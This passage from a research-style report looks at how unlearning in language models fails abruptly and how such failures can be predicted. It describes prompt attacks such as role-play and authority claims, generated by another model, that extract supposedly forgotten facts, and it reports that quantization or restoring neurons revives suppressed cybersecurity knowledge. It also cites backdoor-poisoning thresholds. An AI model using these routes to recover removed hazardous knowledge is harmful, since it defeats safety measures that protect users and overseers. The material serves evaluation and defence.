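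The quanta model is a theory of learning, but it also implies what should happen when a developer removes data and retrains. In the example with a million training examples, skill 50 has 243 examples. The developer could remove 143 of them, leaving 100, without effect, but removing one more would eliminate the skill. A test of that skill would show a sudden failure, while a general benchmark would barely change, because the skill accounts for only 0.024% of the avoidable loss. Skill 77 has 102 examples, so removing three would eliminate it.

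Removing many skills should look gradual on average. Each skill has its own critical number of examples, but there is no critical number of deletion requests. If a developer deletes a random half of the data, the retrained network keeps 55 of its 77 skills, and the remaining loss rises from 0.8% to 1.1%. Removing skills 41 to 60 one at a time would add about 0.5 percentage points of loss over twenty steps, none larger than 0.04 points.

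Dependencies between skills could change this. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each of 32 tasks combined its own component with one that other tasks also used. The task they tracked improved partway when the network learned the task's own component, and again when it learned the shared one. If the network later lost a shared component, all the tasks that used it should get worse at the same time. A series of removal requests could then do little harm until one damaged a component that many skills need.

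This is one possible reason for a collapse like the one Tang and Khanna recorded at the third removal. The simplest version of the quanta model would not predict such a large drop from removing a batch of news articles. However, Tang and Khanna's method did not retrain the model, so the drop could equally have come from an update that damaged weights shared by unrelated skills.

### Conditions that make jumps likely

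The strong claim is that any sufficiently large intervention on a trained network will cause a jump. The evidence fits a weaker claim better, which is that jumps are common under certain conditions:

- The measure follows one skill, fact or behaviour instead of an average over many.
- The behaviour needs several parts that are useless separately, or the network has two distinct solutions and no good one in between.
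- The control parameter passes a point of balance, for example where two solutions become equally good, where the forget term starts to outweigh the retain term, or where a skill has barely enough examples.
- A small deviation can keep growing because nothing limits the size or number of updates.

For a network learning from scratch, small starting weights also make jumps more likely.

A jump does not need all of these conditions. A numerical blow-up, for example, needs only the last, and it can ruin every skill at once. Meeting one of them does not guarantee a jump either. Lelle's backdoor was a single behaviour, but its average success rate still rose gradually.

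## Predicting when a safety modification will fail

A developer who wants to remove 1,000 documents from a model will usually try the method on a few documents first. Suppose that removing 10, 20 and 40 documents lowers utility by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points. A straight line through these results predicts a loss of 10 points at 1,000 documents, but a model that collapses at 300 documents could give the same results in all three trials. In Tang and Khanna's chain of removals, a straight line through the first two scores overestimated the third by about 0.25.

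A large trial is more informative than a small one because, if there is only one threshold, a model that survives the removal of 1,000 documents should also survive smaller removals. The trial should therefore be at least as large as the planned change. In continual unlearning, requests keep arriving, so there is no planned final size and the developer has to keep testing as the chain of requests grows.

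Extrapolation can also seem to fail without any sudden change. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods on the TOFU biographies. Two of them, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the model's input instead of changing its weights. Their forget quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors, which the study calls a collapse.

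However, forget quality is a p-value, which shrinks as the number of questions n grows, even if the unlearned model stays equally far from the retrained one. The approximation 2e^(−nD²) converts each p-value back into D, the largest gap between the two models' distributions:

| Method | Questions | Forget quality | Gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUL | 40 | 0.266 | 0.22 |
| SPUL | 200 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
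| SPUL | 400 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| ICUL | 40 | 0.405 | 0.20 |
| ICUL | 200 | 0.088 | 0.12 |
| ICUL | 400 | 0.006 | 0.12 |

The gap did not grow for either method, so the apparent collapse comes from the larger number of questions.

### Models that break

An unlearned model can fail in three ways. It may lose abilities it should have kept, it may keep the knowledge it was meant to forget without showing it, or it may regain that knowledge later. A test for one failure can miss the others. For example, a broken model can get an excellent score on a test of forgetting.

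For example, *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a newspaper article about Zenglin Shi's research group at Hefei University of Technology, describes a model that handles images and text. After applying an existing unlearning method to it, the group asked which city a person lived in, and the model repeated a single word. It gave the same word when asked about the colour of a person's hair in a picture. This model would have scored well on a test that only counted leaked private facts, so the group also scores whether answers are coherent and whether the model can still describe what a picture shows.

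Damage confined to certain subjects can be harder to find. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated test questions to search for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. Standard benchmarks did not reveal these losses. Because the questions came from a search for damage, the 98.7% figure does not measure how much of its total knowledge the model lost.

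Random testing is a poor way to find such holes. If a hole covers 0.1% of the questions users might ask, a benchmark of 1,000 random questions has a 37% chance of missing it. Testers therefore need questions on subjects close to the forgotten material.

### Knowledge that is only hidden

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. The detailed figures here come from a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

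In the usual test, the model answers 1,987 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark by choosing A, B, C or D. Some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

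This result alone does not prove that the knowledge survived, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong answers from general knowledge. Shone and Dunlap's experiments inside the models are stronger evidence. In several models, they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. But restoring those neurons might have put back part of the missing information.

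Another experiment avoids this problem. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed this shift from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by all the questions can hardly contain the answer to each one, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights. A model can therefore fail the probability test too, as these did before the shift was removed, and still have the knowledge.

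According to 新智元, unlearning hid the models' answers in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR instead suppressed the answer near the output, after it had apparently formed in the middle layers. They did this partly by making neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times for TAR.

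If one mechanism hides many facts, damage to it could release them all at once. Researchers could test this by removing the common shift in small steps and counting how many answers return at each step. Many answers returning at the same step would indicate a threshold. Researchers would also need to plot the answers' probabilities, because an answer's rank can jump when its probability changes only slightly.

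### Attacks that recover hidden answers

Hidden knowledge matters most if a user can extract it without access to the weights. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this was possible after unlearning with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, the four methods in their comparison that change the model. AltPO discourages the forgotten answer and rewards a plausible alternative. The forget set was 40 questions about two fictitious authors.

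A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or claims of authority, and revised those that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. Even fairly direct questions succeeded at least 77.5% of the time.

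These rates need to be compared with those of a model that never saw the biographies, because some answers are easy to guess. In one successful attack, a model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The judge also made mistakes. It gave 0.739 to an answer that called the same author's parents an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. That answer matched 11 of the 14 words in the reference. A human reviewer disagreed with the judge on three of ten answers, including one where the judge had missed a leak.

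Other responses were clearly not guesses. The model unlearned with NPO reproduced verbatim a 27-word sentence about another author's parents. So some of the biographies' content survived unlearning, but the success rates probably overstate how much.

The high forget quality of these models, between 0.765 and 0.999, is weak evidence against this. With only 40 questions, even a gap D of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40. A model can also score well on forget quality while still writing out the right answer, because the metric measures how the model distributes probability between right and wrong answers.

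Whether a modification fails also depends on the type of attack. When the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages and changed nothing else, only 33 of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. That test identified leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed knowledge from forgotten knowledge, and that benchmarks do not test models against attackers who can inspect the weights and adapt.

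### Knowledge that returns after further training

Relearning can restore knowledge that no prompt brings out, but it can also re-teach the model something it no longer knew. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information, which may re-teach the model during the test and make successful unlearning look like a failure. Results also varied considerably between tasks.

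In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a way to reduce this problem. They chose facts that cannot be inferred from one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and then fine-tuned the model on only some. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model the other facts, so their return would suggest that unlearning had not removed them. 新智元 reports that the fine-tuning restored accuracy on these other facts to 88% of its level before unlearning.

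Deeb and Roger later corrected one of their four datasets, which paired names with random birthdays but had mistakenly given some names more than one birthday. After the fix, the test could no longer recover the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have removed them. The model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, while the facts in the other three datasets came from pre-training and were still recoverable. This suggests that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove.

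Only one dataset supports that explanation. Its random birthdays are also unrelated to each other and to anything else the model knows, which might make them easier to remove. Roger considered this plausible but pointed out that the facts in another dataset, about the years of events, were also largely unrelated, and those came back. Facts learned through fine-tuning aren't always easy to remove, either. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to some layers and applied gradient ascent only to others, the birthdays were recoverable. At least some of TOFU's biographies, which are also learned through fine-tuning, survived in the Microsoft experiment.

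The difference matters for thresholds because many experiments use fine-tuned facts. A model that can forget 400 fine-tuned facts without damage may not be able to forget 400 facts from pre-training, because removing those may require a larger update.

Forgetting can also last without much damage to the rest of the model. Sondej and Yang's method resisted relearning far better than the best alternative they tested, and raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.1%.

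Forgotten knowledge can return even without any training. Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that invented NPO) in which rounding unlearned models to 4 bits per weight recovered a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge.

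Compression may undo unlearning partly because rounding erases most small weight changes. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart and unlearning has moved a weight by 0.0005, the weight has about a 5% chance of rounding to a different value than before. If every weight moved by that amount, the compressed unlearned model would share about 95% of its weights with a compressed version of the original. An update small enough to preserve utility may therefore be particularly vulnerable. Developers should test the compressed model that users will receive as well as the full-size one.

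### Estimating collateral damage before unlearning

Some damage may be predictable from the original model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied image generators that have to forget one kind of object but keep similar ones, such as forgetting horses and keeping donkeys. They measured how much the activations for the two overlap before any unlearning. The procedure has three steps:

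1. Record the model's activations for many prompts about the target and about ten candidate neighbours.
2. Keep the candidates whose average activations lie closest to the target's.
3. Count the share of target activations that lie near an activation of one of these neighbours. "Near" means within the median distance between the target's own activations.

The resulting estimate of the overlap κ, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. The number of neighbours included hardly affected it. For horses, mares alone gave 0.78, adding ponies gave 0.81, and adding five more neighbours did not change the estimate.

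Wang and colleagues also prove a minimum amount of damage. Suppose that erasure must lower the probability of drawing the target to at most ε, whatever the prompt. The model's activations for the target then have to move. If a movement of one unit can change that probability by at most L, they must move by at least about (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region that has to move, which gives

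γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where γ limits the average shift in activations for prompts about other concepts. For the same ε and L, the minimum is three times as large for horses as for castles. The proof depends on the assumption that L exists and is the same before and after unlearning.

STEREO, one of the thirteen unlearning methods tested, almost completely erased its targets. Its score for preserving neighbours was 32.0 for castles and 1.8 for dogs, and it fell steadily as the overlap increased. Another method, SEOT, had an average preservation score of 85.1 on the same five targets, but indirect prompts, such as asking for a jockey at a racetrack, still produced the forgotten object 24.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for STEREO.

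The overlap measure is therefore better at ranking concepts under one method than at predicting the damage from an unfamiliar method. It also gives only the minimum damage, and the actual damage can be much worse. Castles had little overlap, yet STEREO preserved their neighbours far less well than SEOT did on average. For methods other than STEREO, the damage did not always increase steadily with overlap.

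A test can also miss the risk if it measures overlap in the wrong part of the model. In the image generator FLUX, the component that processes the prompt showed no measurable overlap for any of the five targets, but unlearning still damaged neighbouring concepts more than unrelated ones.

The formula is linear in κ, so it predicts no critical overlap. A developer can use it to identify which removals are likely to be damaging, but not to predict how strong an update the model can withstand before it collapses.

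### Slowing down near a transition

Signals recorded during training might provide that information. Another LessWrong post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, compares the idea to monitoring a nuclear reactor. Operators track how brittle the reactor vessel has become and can reduce power before the brittleness reaches a limit. A comparable signal in a network would have to change well before the model's behaviour does.

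One candidate warning sign is critical slowing down. As a system approaches a continuous transition, the forces that return it to its previous state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Random disturbances also accumulate, so the system fluctuates more.

The single-weight model of unlearning shows this effect. With the curvatures and learning rate used earlier, a deviation starts to grow when α, the weight of the forget loss, passes 0.5. Below that value it shrinks, but more slowly the closer α gets to 0.5. Adding independent noise of variance 1 at each step gives:

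| α | Factor per step | Steps to halve a deviation | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 11 | 8.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 34 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.49 | 0.998 | 346 | 250 |

An experimenter could locate this threshold without crossing it. The fraction of the deviation that disappears at each step is 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 in the first three rows. These values lie on a straight line that reaches zero at α = 0.5.

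Real networks have too many weights to disturb one by one. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, summarise the training dynamics in a matrix, using a method from quantum chemistry. They track its eigenvalues over a moving window of training and calculate a quantity they call the spectral heat capacity. In physics, heat capacity is related to the size of a system's energy fluctuations. They prove that their version gives early warning of second-order (continuous) transitions through critical slowing down.

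That proof does not cover first-order transitions, which may come without any such warning. Slower recovery also cannot predict a failure caused by one oversized update, such as the ROME edits that disabled even a previously unedited model. A developer who strengthens unlearning quickly may pass the critical value before the slower recovery becomes measurable.

False alarms are also possible, because fluctuations can grow when a batch contains unusual examples or the experimenter has reduced the batch size. Research on other systems gives further reason for caution. Dylewsky (2025), writing about the sudden loss of vegetation in dry regions, notes that neural networks trained to recognise warning signals can generalise to bifurcations, a relatively simple kind of transition. It is less clear how well they generalise to phase transitions in systems with many variables.

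### A peak that comes before the behaviour

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) looked for rapid changes during fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment. They compared the distributions of the model's answers at different stages of training. They also described possible order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had another language model score the answers on them.

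The gradient norm, which measures how steep the loss is at the current weights, peaked before the behaviour changed. Training software calculates the gradient anyway, so monitoring its norm takes little extra computation.

One would expect a delay if behaviour depends on the total movement of the weights. Suppose the updates all point the same way and their size follows a bell curve over time, with a standard deviation of 10 steps. At the peak, the weights have covered half the total distance. If the behaviour changes only after they have covered 90%, it will change about 13 steps after the peak.

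The gradient peak may therefore give some warning, but an observer can recognise a peak only after the norm has started to fall, by which time part of the delay has passed. A difficult batch can also cause a peak without any lasting change in behaviour. Rao and colleagues tested the turn in an adapter's direction and found it unreliable in a similar way.

A warning system can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 updates would ruin a model, and a signal detects 90% of these but also appears in 10% of harmless updates. It would produce 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, and miss 2 harmful updates. The signal would help a developer choose which updates to test more thoroughly, but rejecting every flagged update would discard 98 harmless ones.

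### Finding a threshold by bisection

If no warning signal is reliable enough, the developer can search for the threshold directly. Suppose a model collapses at some number of removed documents between 1 and 1,024. Testing every number would take up to 1,024 runs, but bisection needs only 10. The developer first removes 512 documents from the original model. If it collapses, the threshold is at 512 or below, and the next run removes 256. If it does not, the next run removes 768. Each run halves the number of possible values, so 10 runs reduce 1,024 possibilities to one.

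For a chain of requests, the developer can run the chain once, save the model after each request, and search the saved models by bisection. This reduces the number of evaluations rather than the number of training runs.

Bisection is reliable only if there is a single threshold. Suppose that a model collapses between 301 and 400 documents, works again up to 700 and then collapses for good. The run with 512 documents succeeds, so the search moves upwards, finds the change at 700 and misses the earlier collapse. Scholten and colleagues saw a similar temporary collapse, although they varied training time instead of the number of documents. A few extra runs with fewer documents give some protection against missing such a range.

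The method also needs a cutoff for what counts as a collapse. It will find a crossing point even if utility declines smoothly, so the developer has to take more measurements on both sides of it to tell whether the change is abrupt.

Random variation between runs is a bigger problem. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, all 10 are correct only 35% of the time. Repeating each run with several seeds and taking the majority result helps:

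| Seeds per value | Total runs | Chance that all 10 decisions are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

Assuming a fixed error rate is optimistic, because results usually vary most near the threshold, as they did in Lelle's backdoor experiments. Where half the runs collapse, extra seeds cannot produce a stable majority, but the developer can use them to estimate how the probability of collapse rises with the amount.

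The amount at which half the runs fail is much too high to use as a safety limit. A developer may want the chance of failure to be below 1%. If 10 runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures. The runs should also differ in which documents the method removes.

### From small models to large ones

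Developers can do hundreds of runs on a small model but rarely on a large one, so they would like to find a threshold in a small model and calculate where it lies in a larger one. To do this, they need to know how the threshold depends on model size, and that relationship differs among the known examples.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a classic result for the perceptron, a very simple network. Its ability to learn random patterns changes sharply at a critical ratio of training examples to weights, so with ten times as many weights, the change occurs at ten times as many examples. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of documents needed to install a backdoor hardly changed with model size. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact fell with model size,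 in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −1.152.

If a threshold is at 100 (in the appropriate unit) for a model with 1 billion weights, these rules would put it at 1,000, 100 or 7 for a model with 10 billion. None of the rules comes from research on unlearning. The clearest hint from that research is that a 14-billion-weight model kept far more of its utility after gradient ascent than an 8-billion-weight model did, but the learning rates also differed.

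A transition may also disappear as models grow. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found an apparently continuous transition in the connections between neurons early in training. This transition gradually faded in larger models. It came earlier at higher learning rates, but batch size did not affect it. An experimenter who changes both the learning rate and the model size could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

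Many continuous transitions share the same critical exponents, so physicists can often apply results from one material to another. But the critical temperature differs between materials. Even if neural networks shared exponents, developers would have to measure the critical value separately. The review of small transformers also cites a warning that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, which makes "phase transition" more a metaphor than a literal description.

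A more practical approach is to measure the threshold at several model sizes, fit a formula, and check its prediction on a larger model before relying on it. For example, a developer could fit a power law to the thresholds of models with 1, 2 and 4 billion weights and test it on one with 8 billion. The prediction becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.2 in either direction, the predicted threshold could be off by a factor of 1.6 for a model ten times as large and 2.5 for one a hundred times as large.
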